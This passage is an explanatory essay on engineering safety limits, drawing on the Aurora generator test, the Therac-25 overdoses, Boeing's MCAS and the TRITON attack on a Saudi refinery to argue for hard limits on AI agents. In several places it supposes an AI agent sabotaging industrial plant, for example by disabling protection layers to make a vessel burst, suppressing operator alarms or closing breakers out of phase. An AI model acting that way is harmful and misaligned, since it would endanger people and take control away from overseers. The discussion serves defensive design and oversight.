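Zeller, an engineer at the relay manufacturer Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories (SEL), argues that the testers left out obvious protection. The engine had no vibration switches and no limit on overspeed. The relay had a synchronism check, which prevents a breaker from closing when the two sides are out of step, but the testers disabled it as part of the simulated attack. Kevin Perry, a retired grid security auditor, similarly says in Energy Central's *Do we still need to worry about a big cyberattack* that the testers deliberately misconfigured the relay to connect at 120 degrees.

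Weiss and three colleagues deny this in Power Magazine's *What You Need to Know (and Don’t) About the AURORA Vulnerability* (2013). They say that relay experts planned the test to reflect real conditions and disabled nothing. Weiss, who checked with the person who designed and ran the test, adds that no one installed software on the relay or bypassed its protection. Gizmodo attributes the damage to "twenty-one lines of malicious code", while Weiss says there were none. If the test used a short script to send ordinary commands, that might explain some of the disagreement about code, but the accounts of the synchronism check contradict each other. Both sides also have an interest in the answer, since Zeller's employer sells relays that it says can handle the problem and Weiss's group was promoting extra hardware.

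*Myth or Reality* (Zeller, 2011) examines fourteen common generator protection functions and finds that, with typical settings, ten would not operate during an Aurora attack. Engineers build delays into these functions so that harmless disturbances don't shut generators down, and an attack can be over before the delay ends. A synchronism check at the generator's own breaker may not help either, because the voltages on both sides of that breaker still match when a breaker farther along the line opens. Zeller concludes that on an unprotected system the vulnerability "is a reality".

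Another objection is that an outsider would need a lot of luck. Zeller says the attacker has to know the local network, find an unencrypted connection, obtain one or two passwords and avoid alerting the operators. This is a reasonable argument that an attack by an outsider was unlikely in 2007, and security has improved since, according to Energy Central's article. The argument is much weaker for an AI agent that already has the utility's passwords.

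The Energy Central article also points out that losing one small generator would hardly disturb the grid, which has enough redundancy to handle several failures at once. The test supports this, since the grid around it was unaffected. But a factory owner has less redundancy than the grid. Weiss notes that reconnecting out of step can damage large electric motors, and cites an American data centre that lost its cooling plant's motors when the local utility's relay reclosed. Nobody could establish whether that was an attack or an accident.

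### What screening commands would have missed

A breaker's job is to carry out two commands, "open" and "close". In Control Global's *Engineering and network security*, Weiss describes Aurora as an attack through "legitimate control pathways" that may involve no malware, so a malware scan could have found nothing wrong. A list of forbidden commands would have helped only if it included "close", but then the generator could never have supplied the grid.

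The same "close" command is harmless at 5 degrees out of phase and destructive at 120, so a filter that reads only the command can't tell the two cases apart. It would have to measure the voltages on both sides of the breaker at that instant, as a synchronism check does. Without such a check, the worst-case bound *B* for an agent with only these two commands is still a destroyed generator.

An agent could cause that outcome without intending it. EPRI notes that an ordinary switching mistake can have the same effect as an attack. Suppose an agent is trying to restore power quickly and closes the breaker at a random point after the generator has drifted. If every angle is equally likely, the mismatch will be more than 40 degrees in either direction about 78% of the time (280/360).

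The dispute over the test affects how much authority an agent would need to cause such damage. If Weiss is right, permission to operate the breaker was enough. If Zeller and Perry are right, the testers also had to change the relay's settings, so a utility could prevent such damage by letting an agent operate the breaker but not change those settings. Either way, the relay accepted every instruction because it came from someone with an engineer's access.

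### The countermeasure, and whether an agent could reprogram it

EPRI considers a synchronism check the most effective protection if utilities fit one to every breaker that can separate the generator from the grid. The alternative is a hardware mitigation device, a separate unit near the generator or motor that detects the separation and disconnects the machine before anyone can reconnect it out of step. Two companies, Cooper Power Systems and SEL, sold these devices in 2013.

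The name "hardware" is misleading because these devices are digital relays with adjustable settings. Against an agent that can reach those settings over a network, they are only a software limit. Weiss reports that at a 2016 conference the security company Mission Secure took complete control of an SEL-751A, the model that the Power Magazine article had recommended. It locked out the operators and removed the relay's ability to disconnect anything. The team had no background in protective relays, although a substation manager helped make the scenarios credible.

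Zeller suggests a stronger arrangement, in which a second relay supervises the first and has no communications or outside connections. It has a different password and is kept in a separately secured place. Although the second relay runs software, it is a hard limit for an agent working remotely.

EPRI describes older technology that would also work. An electromechanical synchronism-check relay, wired in series with the breaker's closing circuit, could block an attack over the network if the relay reacts quickly enough. A lockout relay holds the breaker open after a trip until someone resets it. Most lockout relays in service are electromechanical and therefore immune to hacking. But the utility may have to give up automatic reclosing, which restores power after a passing fault, or remote control of the breaker. None of these measures would stop a knowledgeable person inside the substation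 from wiring around them.

### Why so few utilities installed it

In 2013, the Power Magazine article reported that only two utilities were installing hardware mitigation devices, both in a programme with the Department of Defense. Weiss gave the same number in 2020 and wrote in 2025 that interest had remained low, but gave no new count. These figures come from people who worked on the programme and cover only utilities installing these devices, not those that instead added synchronism checks or closing delays, which Zeller thought would usually be enough.

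Price does not seem to have been the main obstacle. The Power Magazine article puts each device at less than a few thousand dollars and estimates that a utility with 20 substations would need 10 to 80 of them. If each cost $3,000, 80 devices would cost $240,000 before installation, while a large industrial customer can lose more than a million dollars a day during a shutdown. But the utility would pay for the devices, and much of that loss would fall on the customer.

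Utilities also had no obligation to buy them. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, issued an advisory in June 2007 and a formal recommendation in October 2010. NERC (2010) required companies to report their progress every six months until mitigation was complete, but did not require them to install anything. Their reports were not necessarily reliable. According to Nextgov's *Hill* (2008), members of a House subcommittee accused NERC of deliberately misleading them after it cited a survey of the industry's progress. Ed Markey's office (2013) released a wider survey of grid security, with answers from more than 100 utilities. Most complied only with mandatory standards and had not carried out NERC's voluntary recommendations.

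The rules may even have discouraged utilities from installing the devices. NERC's 2007 advisory called on utilities to classify relays that could endanger important rotating machines as critical cyber assets, which brought extra documentation and audits. The Power Magazine article suggests that utilities held back because fitting the devices could have put more of their substations under these rules.

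Engineers had a more serious technical objection, that a device able to disconnect a generator in a fraction of a second might do so when nothing was wrong. The consultancy Quanta Technology raised this concern in a 2011 study for the utility Dominion. EPRI's report, for which Quanta was also the contractor, found that no available function could detect every separation without ever tripping by mistake. Zeller likewise warned that an unnecessary shutdown is costly enough for owners to look at alternatives first. The two-utility programme was supposed to show that the devices would not make the grid less reliable, but Weiss's later articles give no measured rate of false trips. Without that rate, a utility could not easily weigh more frequent false trips against the risk of a rare disaster.

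Some companies may not have understood the problem. EPRI found that most utility protection staff knew little about Aurora, and the government restricted much of the technical information until 2014. Control Global's *Are utilities and others still blinded by the real threat of Aurora* describes one utility that concluded it did not need an Aurora fix because General Electric, its relay supplier, did not offer one.

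## Therac-25 and the Boeing 737 MAX: limits removed or widened during design

The makers of the Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer, and the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner, started with limits and weakened them during design. On the Therac-25, software checks replaced many of the hardware safeguards of an earlier model. On the 737 MAX, Boeing let an automatic function move part of the tail about four times as far as the company first planned.

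### From hardware interlocks to software checks

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes a machine with two treatment modes. In electron mode, it treated tumours near the surface with an electron beam, which magnets spread to a safe concentration. In X-ray mode, the electrons struck a target and produced X-rays, which reach deeper tissue. A cone-shaped filter evened out the X-rays but absorbed most of them, so this mode needed a beam current about 100 times greater.

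A turntable carried the equipment for both modes and moved the right set into the beam's path. In a third position, it held a mirror and a light that helped staff line up the patient while the beam was off. The main danger was that the beam would fire at X-ray strength with the turntable in the wrong position, because the target and filter would not be in the beam's path.

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) and a French partner had developed the earlier Therac-20 by adding a computer to a machine that could already work without one. The Therac-20 kept that machine's interlocks, mechanisms that block a dangerous action unless a stated condition is met. It also had independent circuits that monitored how the magnets spread the electron beam.

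AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer and chose not to duplicate all of this hardware. Three small switches still sensed the turntable's position, but software read them and decided whether to allow the beam, so a hard limit had become a software limit. Leveson and Turner say that more companies were making the same choice, because they either thought hardware backups were not worth the expense or trusted software more.

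In its March 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25, AECL assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and it left out any that remained. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, or one in 100 billion, without explaining the figure.

### The timing fault and the six overdoses

On 21 March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and Leveson and Turner explain that the program checked for edits only in the first part of that time. It missed her correction and kept the beam at its X-ray settings. A different part of the program did read the correction and set the turntable to the electron position. Nothing in the software appears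 to have checked whether the beam settings matched the turntable position.

The screen showed "beam ready". When the operator turned the beam on, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which her manual did not explain. It also showed that only 6 of the 202 units she had requested had been delivered, because the beam had overwhelmed the radiation detectors. She was used to harmless interruptions, so she pressed "P" to proceed and the machine fired again. The video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken, so she could not tell that the patient was trying to get off the table.

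His prescription was 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), but later simulations suggested that he received 16,500 to 25,000. He was the fourth of six patients known to have received massive overdoses from the eleven Therac-25 machines in use.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
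| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown | Scarring and minor disability |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Died of the overdose |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Died of the overdose |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died of complications; already terminally ill |

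These doses are uncertain because hospitals that reproduced the Tyler fault measured very different amounts on different machines. The figure for the second Tyler patient is AECL's measurement under the same conditions. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads.

Leveson and Turner explain that a separate fault caused the last overdose. The program skipped its check of the turntable if a one-byte counter was at zero. A routine that ran several hundred times during set-up added one to the counter on each pass. A byte can't hold a number above 255, so the counter rolled over to zero on every 256th pass. The operator gave the "set" command at exactly that moment, so the program skipped the check and the beam came on with the mirror in its path.

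Nine months earlier, AECL had told hospitals to remove the cap from the key that moved the cursor up and to tape its electrical contacts open. This physical limit blocked only the route that had led to the Tyler overdoses.

A more general remedy was a new circuit that shut the beam off after a single pulse above a fixed threshold, independently of the computer. Previously, the software had waited for three consecutive high readings, which took 0.3 seconds. The new circuit responded to the radiation itself, so its designers did not have to predict the next software fault. An AECL manager said that the changes planned after the Tyler accidents would have prevented the last overdose, but AECL had not yet installed them when it happened.

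The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also required a hardware interlock on the turntable. Reviewers later inspected the software that spread the beam and selected its energy. They found no errors, but the code was too complex for them to be confident in it. According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, AECL therefore gave both functions interlocks that did not depend on the computer.

### Why the older machine had looked safe

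After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, wanted to know whether the Therac-20 had the same fault. His centre trained students on one, and its fuses and circuit breakers had been tripping ever since the centre acquired it, sometimes three times a week when a new class started and then not at all for months. Borger found that new students edited their entries in unusual ways, and that certain sequences blew the fuses. The bug that caused the Tyler overdoses was also causing these failures, but on the Therac-20 it was only a nuisance because protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

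The Therac-20's clean injury record was therefore evidence about the software and the hardware together. Suppose the software sets up a dangerous beam *f* times a year, and the interlocks fail to stop it with probability *q*. Then:

injuries per year = *f* × *q*

In an invented example where *f* is 20 and *q* is one in 10,000, the machine injures someone about once in 500 years. Hospitals' injury records would look much the same if *f* were zero. A designer who looked only at injuries might reasonably conclude that the interlocks were unnecessary, but without them *q* becomes 1 and the same software injures 20 people a year.

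AECL had reused some Therac-20 routines in the Therac-25, apparently without its quality assurance manager knowing. The Therac-25's reliability in service then added to the false confidence. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that the machine's software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and that AECL mistook this reliability for safety.

The fault had been blowing fuses for years, but nobody connected the blown fuses with the software. A company that wants to loosen a limit on an AI agent because nothing has gone wrong needs to know how many times the limit stopped the agent, which is the equivalent of counting the blown fuses. If the limit blocked 150 commands in a year without accidents, that is a reason to keep it. Zero blocked commands would be more reassuring, but still weak evidence of how the agent would behave in situations it has not yet met.

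Three decades after the accidents, Leveson (2017) reported in *The Therac-25* that software was still often replacing standard hardware safeguards in medical devices, aircraft, nuclear power plants and weapons. Software often controlled the hardware backups that remained.

### How MCAS gained authority

To compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus, Boeing developed the 737 MAX by fitting larger engines to its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The engines made the aircraft less stable in some situations at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. When a sensor reported a high angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

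Boeing originally designed MCAS to move the 737 MAX's stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees per activation. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on the first of two crashes, found that Boeing later extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. AirInsight, which quotes the findings, adds that Boeing's hazard analysis rated an unintended MCAS movement in normal flight as "Major", a category that did not require the company to analyse the failure more rigorously.

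The increase from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees had a plausible aerodynamic basis. The force on a stabiliser grows roughly with the square of airspeed, so at half the speed the stabiliser must move about four times as far for the same effect, which is about the size of the increase. But MCAS relied on a single sensor and could activate repeatedly. If a pilot moved the stabiliser back with the trim switches on the control wheel, MCAS waited five seconds after the pilot released the switches and pushed the nose down again if the reading was still high.

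On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off, killing 157. In both crashes, a false reading from one sensor repeatedly activated MCAS. The Indonesian investigators told the victims' families that MCAS relied too heavily on a single sensor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

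Engineers at Boeing had noticed both weaknesses. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, dates the concern about a single sensor to 2015. Senior managers approved the MCAS redesign in March 2016, and by June employees were asking whether pilots could counteract repeated activation. The report says that Boeing did not investigate these concerns thoroughly enough and that colleagues dismissed some of them. Boeing did not pass the concerns on to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and no rule required it to. The chief project engineer told investigators that he had approved MCAS without knowing that it depended on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

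### Why a limit on each movement was not enough

Let *c* be the furthest that one activation can move the stabiliser, *n* the number of activations, and *S* the distance left before the stabiliser reaches its physical stop. If nobody moves it back, the total movement is:

*D* = min(*n* × *c*, *S*)

If nothing limits *n*, the worst case is *S*, however small *c* is. The limit on each movement only affects how many activations it takes to reach *S*. Suppose, as a round figure, that the stabiliser has 5 degrees left to travel.

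| Number of activations | Limit of 0.6° each | Limit of 2.5° each | Limit of 2.5° each and 2.5° in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6° | 2.5° | 2.5° |
| 2 | 1.2° | 5.0° | 2.5° |
| 5 | 3.0° | 5.0° | 2.5° |
| 9 | 5.0° | 5.0° | 2.5° |

So the original limit of 0.6 degrees would not have bounded the total either. Reaching the stop would have taken nine uncorrected activations instead of two.

Those extra activations matter if a pilot is correcting the movement. A pilot who moves the stabiliser back by up to 2 degrees after each activation could undo every 0.6-degree movement completely, and so manage the fault indefinitely. Under the wider limit, each 2.5-degree movement would leave half a degree uncorrected. After five rounds the stabiliser would be 2.5 degrees out of place, and the sixth activation would take it to the stop.

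The last safeguard against an unintended MCAS activation was therefore a procedural limit, the pilot's response, and Boeing had reason to doubt it. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to such an activation in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". The House committee found that Boeing never shared this with the FAA, its customers or pilots. On the day managers approved the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove all references to MCAS from the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed.

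A limit on the total would have stopped the movement at 2.5 degrees even if the sensor had stayed wrong for the whole flight. That would have saved the aircraft only if the pilots could still raise the nose with the control column, which is harder at higher speed. The designers would have to find the largest movement a pilot can overcome in the worst conditions and set the limit below it.

Boeing adopted this principle when it redesigned MCAS after the crashes. The new version activates only if both sensors agree, and only once in response to a false reading, so *n* is 1 and the total can't exceed *c*. Boeing says the pilot can always override that maximum with the control column. But these are software limits, and Boeing could widen them again in a later update.

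The physical stop offers little help because it has to allow the wide range of stabiliser positions that pilots need to balance the aircraft at different speeds and loads. A hard limit on MCAS alone would need a separate device that measured how far MCAS had moved the stabiliser in total and disconnected MCAS at a set limit.

Engineers can often limit the resulting state instead of counting actions. If an AI agent may raise the pressure setpoint of a refinery vessel by only 1 bar at a time, ten commands can still take it from 30 bar to 40. A controller that refuses any setpoint above 30 bar prevents this, however many commands the agent sends. Limits on cumulative trading losses work the same way. When many agents act at once, they need a shared total, because the number of actions, *n*, then includes all of theirs.

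The Therac-25 had the opposite weakness. It limited the number of attempts but not the dose from each. An operator could press "P" no more than five times before the machine required a complete reset. In Hamilton, the machine fired five times, displayed "no dose" each time, and delivered an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads in total. If the attempts were equal, each gave 2,600 to 3,400 rads, at least 13 times a typical treatment. Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to make such faults stop the treatment, but AECL only reduced the retries from five to three. At the same dose per attempt, three attempts could still have delivered 7,800 to 10,200 rads. The single-pulse circuit was a better remedy because it reduced *c*.

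### Recalculating the bound when authority grows

Suppose designers have worked out the worst-case bound *B* for an agent's set of possible actions *A*, then add actions to create a larger set *A′*. Every old action is still available, so the worst one is too:

*B*(*A′*) ≥ *B*(*A*)

New authority can only raise the bound or leave it unchanged. Until someone repeats the analysis, the old figure is only a minimum for the new system. Removing an interlock has the same effect as adding an action, because it lets the computer do something the hardware used to prevent.

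The analysis of MCAS had to cover repeated 2.5-degree movements, not just one, combined with a false sensor reading and a crew that did not know what was happening. An AI agent would need a similar review before it received a higher spending limit, a new tool or permission to retry a failed command. Some of these changes look minor and the review costs money, so the temptation to classify them as routine is strong. The House committee found that in 2013 Boeing tried to keep MCAS from counting as a new function in order to avoid more certification work and pilot training.

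The committee's account of Boeing's 787 Dreamliner shows how production schedules can add to the pressure. Boeing had put copper foil on part of the wing to spread the current and heat of a lightning strike, which might otherwise ignite the fuel inside. In late 2018 Boeing decided the foil was unnecessary and built about 40 sets of wings without it before the FAA had approved the change. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing rejected the change in February 2019 because its experts thought it raised the risk of ignition. FAA managers overturned that decision a week later. The managers may have been right about the risk, but by then a refusal would have meant scrapping finished wings, which made it harder to judge fairly whether the physical safeguard was necessary.

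### What interlocks could not have fixed

Leveson and Turner advise engineers not to remove standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control, and not to give software sole responsibility for safety. But they also warn that accidents usually have organisational and managerial causes as well as technical ones, and that fixing only the specific cause of one accident is unlikely to prevent the next. AECL therefore probably needed to do more than keep the old hardware.

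AECL's record supports this. A consultant recommended an independent check on the turntable's position in September 1985, and the Canadian regulator asked for one in November. AECL still had not installed it in March 1986, when the first Tyler patient received his overdose. According to the hospital's physicist, AECL said after that accident that it knew of no other overexposures, although it had investigated the Hamilton accident months before. When the Vancouver clinic added its own interlock to its Therac-25, AECL called it redundant.

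Exaggerated safety figures also did harm. After the Hamilton accident, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the failure. It told hospitals that its repair had made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. Staff at Yakima later said this claim was one reason they had not suspected the machine when their first patient was burned.

Better interlocks would probably have prevented most of these injuries, but they would not have made AECL investigate complaints. A company that dismisses reports of burns may also dismiss reports of blown fuses, or let its interlocks wear out. Leveson's 2017 article describes a more disciplined organisation, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only verifiable evidence and excludes probabilities about future events. The navy had lost a submarine about every three years before it set up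 the programme in 1963, and none of the submarines in the programme had sunk in the 54 years since. At the old rate, it would have lost about 18. Submarine design and operations also changed over those decades, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the rule about evidence.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's work to AI and argues that design choices in the model alone cannot make an AI system safe. It argues that designers should expect the model to fail, then examine the fail-safe mechanisms around it and the institutions responsible for them. Much of that scrutiny of the Therac-25 came from customers. A hospital physicist in Tyler worked out how to reproduce Malfunction 54 when AECL's engineers could not, and the machine's users pressed for extra hardware. At a meeting in March 1987, the users asked to see the source code, but AECL refused.

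## The 2017 attack on a Saudi plant's safety system

Designers removed limits from the Therac-25 and the 737 MAX. The Petro Rabigh refinery in Saudi Arabia had a physical limit, but in 2017 somebody had left it switched off. Intruders reached the computers that were supposed to shut the plant down in an emergency and installed malicious software, known as TRITON or TRISIS, that could have prevented the shutdown.

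### What happened at Petro Rabigh

Petro Rabigh refines oil and makes more than five million tons of petrochemicals a year on a 3,000-acre site by the Red Sea. Its emergency shutdown relied on Triconex safety controllers from the French company Schneider Electric. Attackers had broken in by May 2017, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *TRITON Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022).

On 2 June, one controller shut down and halted the refinery. Schneider's specialists tested it on site, took it back to their laboratory and found nothing very unusual, according to a 2019 investigation by E&E News. They blamed a mechanical fault, and the refinery restarted after seven days. The intruders kept access for another two months. At 7:43 pm on 4 August, six controllers began a safety shutdown, although control room staff saw nothing wrong. This outage lasted ten days, and investigators found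 the malware.

Neither shutdown caused physical damage. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) explains that the malware gave the intruders complete remote control of the safety system. If the plant had then become dangerous, the controllers might not have responded. Julian Gutmanis, who reportedly led the investigation, described the worst case as explosions and a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide. The intruders would also have had to wait for a dangerous condition or create one. Investigators believed the intruders had also breached the ordinary control system, which would probably have let them create one. The damage would then have depended on relief valves and other mechanical protection.

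A mistake by the intruders prevented this. The FBI attributes the August shutdown to bugs in the malware. Each controller compares the programs on its redundant processors, and Idaho National Laboratory reports that this check failed. The designers deserve some credit for making the controllers stop the plant when such a check fails. But more careful intruders might not have caused the failure, so the outcome is poor evidence that the safety system could withstand an attack.

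The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* announced charges in March 2022 against a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute. The indictment alleges that the conspirators wanted the plant to run unsafely while appearing to run normally, and that in 2018 they tried and failed to hack an American company with similar refineries. No court has tested these allegations.

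### The key in the wrong position

Each Triconex controller has a key switch, which an engineer turns to "program" to load new instructions and should turn back afterwards. ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)*, a US government advisory, confirms that the intruders could install the malware only on a controller whose switch was set to "program". At Petro Rabigh, somebody had left the switches on six controllers in that position.

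A remote intruder can't turn a key, so the switch should have been a hard limit on installing the malware. But it worked only if staff remembered to turn it back, which is a procedural limit. The podcast Darknet Diaries suggests they didn't because the controllers were ten minutes' walk away. An engineer working from the control room would have had to make two round trips for each change, or about 40 minutes of walking. If an AI agent proposed several changes a day, engineers would be much more tempted to leave the key turned.

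The key also gave no protection once the malware was installed. CISA's *HatMan* (2019), a US government analysis of TRITON under another name, found that an infected controller would accept the intruders' commands "regardless of key switch position". This suggests that the switch relied on software in the controller to block commands. A switch that physically disconnected the programming line would have been harder to bypass.

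Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reported Schneider's advice to remove the key and secure it whenever nobody is programming the controller. The FBI also recommends checking the keys regularly and showing an alarm on operators' screens whenever a switch is in "program" mode. These measures are cheap, but an agent that runs the operators' screens might be able to hide the alarm. A warning lamp wired directly to the switch would avoid that problem.

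### What a safety integrity level measures

*Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) describes a safety instrumented system, or emergency shutdown system, for a chemical reactor. The control system reads the liquid level and adjusts a valve to keep the level steady. A second level sensor sends its readings to a safety controller, which closes a different valve if the reactor is about to overflow.

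Engineers give each such safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. A SIL 1 function fails once in every 10 to 100 times the plant needs it, and each higher level cuts that rate tenfold. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) puts the rate for SIL 4 at once in every 10,000 to 100,000 times.

However, Adler and Klaes point out that these targets apply only to random hardware faults, such as a worn-out relay. The standards treat every software fault as systematic, meaning it has a definite cause and persists until somebody changes the design. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives the example of two parts of a program that wrongly use the same variable at the same time. Counting past failures won't reveal such a flaw if the circumstances that trigger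 it have not yet occurred. The standards prescribe careful software development methods for each SIL but set no figure for how well those methods must work. A SIL rating therefore does not give the probability that the software will fail or that an intruder will rewrite it.

### Layer of protection analysis

Engineers decide how reliable a safety system must be by layer of protection analysis, or LOPA. They estimate how often something goes wrong, then list the safeguards that could stop it from becoming an accident. A safeguard counts as an independent protection layer only if it works whether or not the others have failed. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) gives the formula, which for three layers is:

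accidents per year = *f* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃

Here *f* is the number of starting faults per year, and each *p* is the probability that a layer fails when needed. If the result is above the company's target, engineers add a layer or make an existing one more reliable.

Suppose the outlet of a heated vessel becomes blocked once every ten years, so *f* is 0.1. The control system should turn down the furnace, but fails 1 time in 10. The safety instrumented system should cut off the fuel, but fails 1 time in 1,000. The relief valve fails 1 time in 100. The vessel then bursts 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.0000001 times a year, or once every ten million years.

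Suppose an AI agent controls the first two layers and is trying to make the vessel burst. It can disable both layers, then either wait for a blockage or cause one.

| | Random failures | Agent disables two layers and waits | Agent also causes the blockage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting fault | 0.1 a year | 0.1 a year | Whenever it chooses |
| Control system fails | 1 in 10 | Always | Always |
| Safety system fails | 1 in 1,000 | Always | Always |
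| Relief valve fails | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Vessel bursts | Once in 10 million years | Once in 1,000 years | 1 chance in 100 when it tries |

Waiting makes the accident 10,000 times as frequent. If the agent also causes the blockage, the frequency of natural blockages no longer matters, and only the valve can prevent the burst.

The figure for the valve is also uncertain. A table from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) gives relief valves a 1 in 100 chance of failure, assuming the plant inspects and maintains them. The published estimates behind that figure range from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000. A neglected valve could therefore be ten times as likely to fail as the example assumes.

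Adding a human operator may not help much. Analysts using layer of protection analysis (LOPA) commonly assume that an operator fails to respond properly to an alarm 1 time in 10. But the alarm often comes from the control system, and if an agent that controls that system suppresses the alarm, even an alert operator will fail to respond every time.

### Why multiplying the probabilities goes wrong

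The probability that two layers both fail is:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

If the failures are independent, the first layer's failure doesn't change the probability that the second fails, so engineers can use the second layer's ordinary failure rate. In the example, this gives 1/10 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. An agent that has defeated the first layer to burst the vessel will attack the second as well. If it controls both layers, the last term is 1, however rarely the second layer fails by accident.

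Ginter (2026), in *How Much Is Enough?*, objects to treating sophisticated attacks as random. Repeating an attack on the same plant will almost always produce the same result, whether that was success or failure, and a competent attacker rehearses to remove chance. On this view, "1 in 1,000" does not describe a safety controller under attack, because the outcome depends on whether the attacker is able to rewrite it.

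Tantawy and colleagues keep the probabilities but drop the assumption of independence. Control and safety systems often exchange data over a network link, so an intruder who takes over one may be able to reach the other. In their example, a reactor overflow could kill two or more people, and the target is at most one overflow in a million years. Ordinary LOPA, which ignores attacks, requires a safety system that fails at most once in 113 demands. If a direct attack on the safety system has a 0.3% chance of succeeding, and an intruder in the control system has a 4.3% chance of crossing the link, the safety hardware must fail at most once in 500 demands. Both requirements are within SIL 2, so a company that specified only the level could miss the difference.

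More reliable hardware can compensate only up to a point. By Tantawy and colleagues' formula, if a direct attack has more than about a 0.67% chance of success, even hardware that never fails can't meet the target. If the controller were left in "program" mode, an agent with the safety engineer's password would have a chance close to 100%. They admit there are no agreed data on how likely attacks are to succeed, and offer their figures only as an illustration. This uncertainty is a good reason to prefer a layer the attacker can't reach, because its reliability doesn't depend on those figures.

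Layers can also fail together when nobody is attacking them. In the 1980s, Leveson and John Knight found that separately written versions of the same program tended to fail on the same inputs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repeat of that experiment in which 48 programs written by AI coding agents also had substantial shared failures. Installing two safety controllers with different software is better than installing two copies of the same one, but multiplying their failure rates still underestimates the chance that both will fail.

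The same problem affects software checks on AI agents. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which several safety techniques all fail together once in ten billion times, but only if their failures are independent. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this assumption on 560 agent actions that a safety check should have blocked. Two AI models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their failures had been independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases, but this happened in 5.2%, almost five times as many. A fixed set of rules combined with one AI judge missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent.

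Yang's result supports combining different kinds of safeguard, but nobody in the test tried to evade both the rules and the judge. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in an unfamiliar set of cases. So the rules and the judge were independent only for the kinds of action Yang tested.

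### Keeping one layer out of reach

The most direct remedy is to put the safety system on its own network. ICS-CERT and the FBI both recommend this, and advise plants never to connect the safety system's programming computers to anything else. Petro Rabigh's safety system was connected to the operations network, against best practice. Such connections can be useful, though, because the safety system's sensors often provide readings that operators can't get elsewhere. Separation also depends partly on procedure, since a technician can join the networks with a cable or carry malware across on a USB drive.

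A one-way data link lets the readings out without letting commands in. It has a laser on the safety side and a light sensor on the other, with no hardware for sending anything back. Software copies the readings to a server where operators can use them. A configuration error may let an attack through a firewall, but it can't make the light sensor transmit. In the example by Tantawy and colleagues, a one-way link out of the safety system would relax the reliability requirement from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 210, even if direct attacks remained as likely to succeed.

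Singapore's code of practice for critical infrastructure allows connections from industrial to office networks only where operation requires them, and data may flow only outward. A one-way link of this kind stops an AI agent in the office from sending commands to the plant, but it doesn't contain an agent that already runs the control system. To contain that agent, the plant needs a one-way link between the control and safety systems, and it must keep the agent off the computers that program the safety system.

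One-way links block remote repairs and software updates as well as attacks, so somebody has to bring updates in by hand, and that person's laptop can carry malware in. Ginter calls one-way links the only universally applicable measure in Idaho National Laboratory's database of engineered controls. He works for Waterfall Security, which sells them, but the FBI also recommends them for safety systems.

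Analogue wiring is simpler. A sensor can represent a pressure as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps. The wire carries only that one number, so malware can't travel along it, although a false reading can if someone tampers with the sensor. An optical isolator ensures that the signal travels only one way. Ginter says that plants most commonly use this method to connect safety systems to the rest of their automation, but that it becomes expensive and clumsy for tens or hundreds of values.

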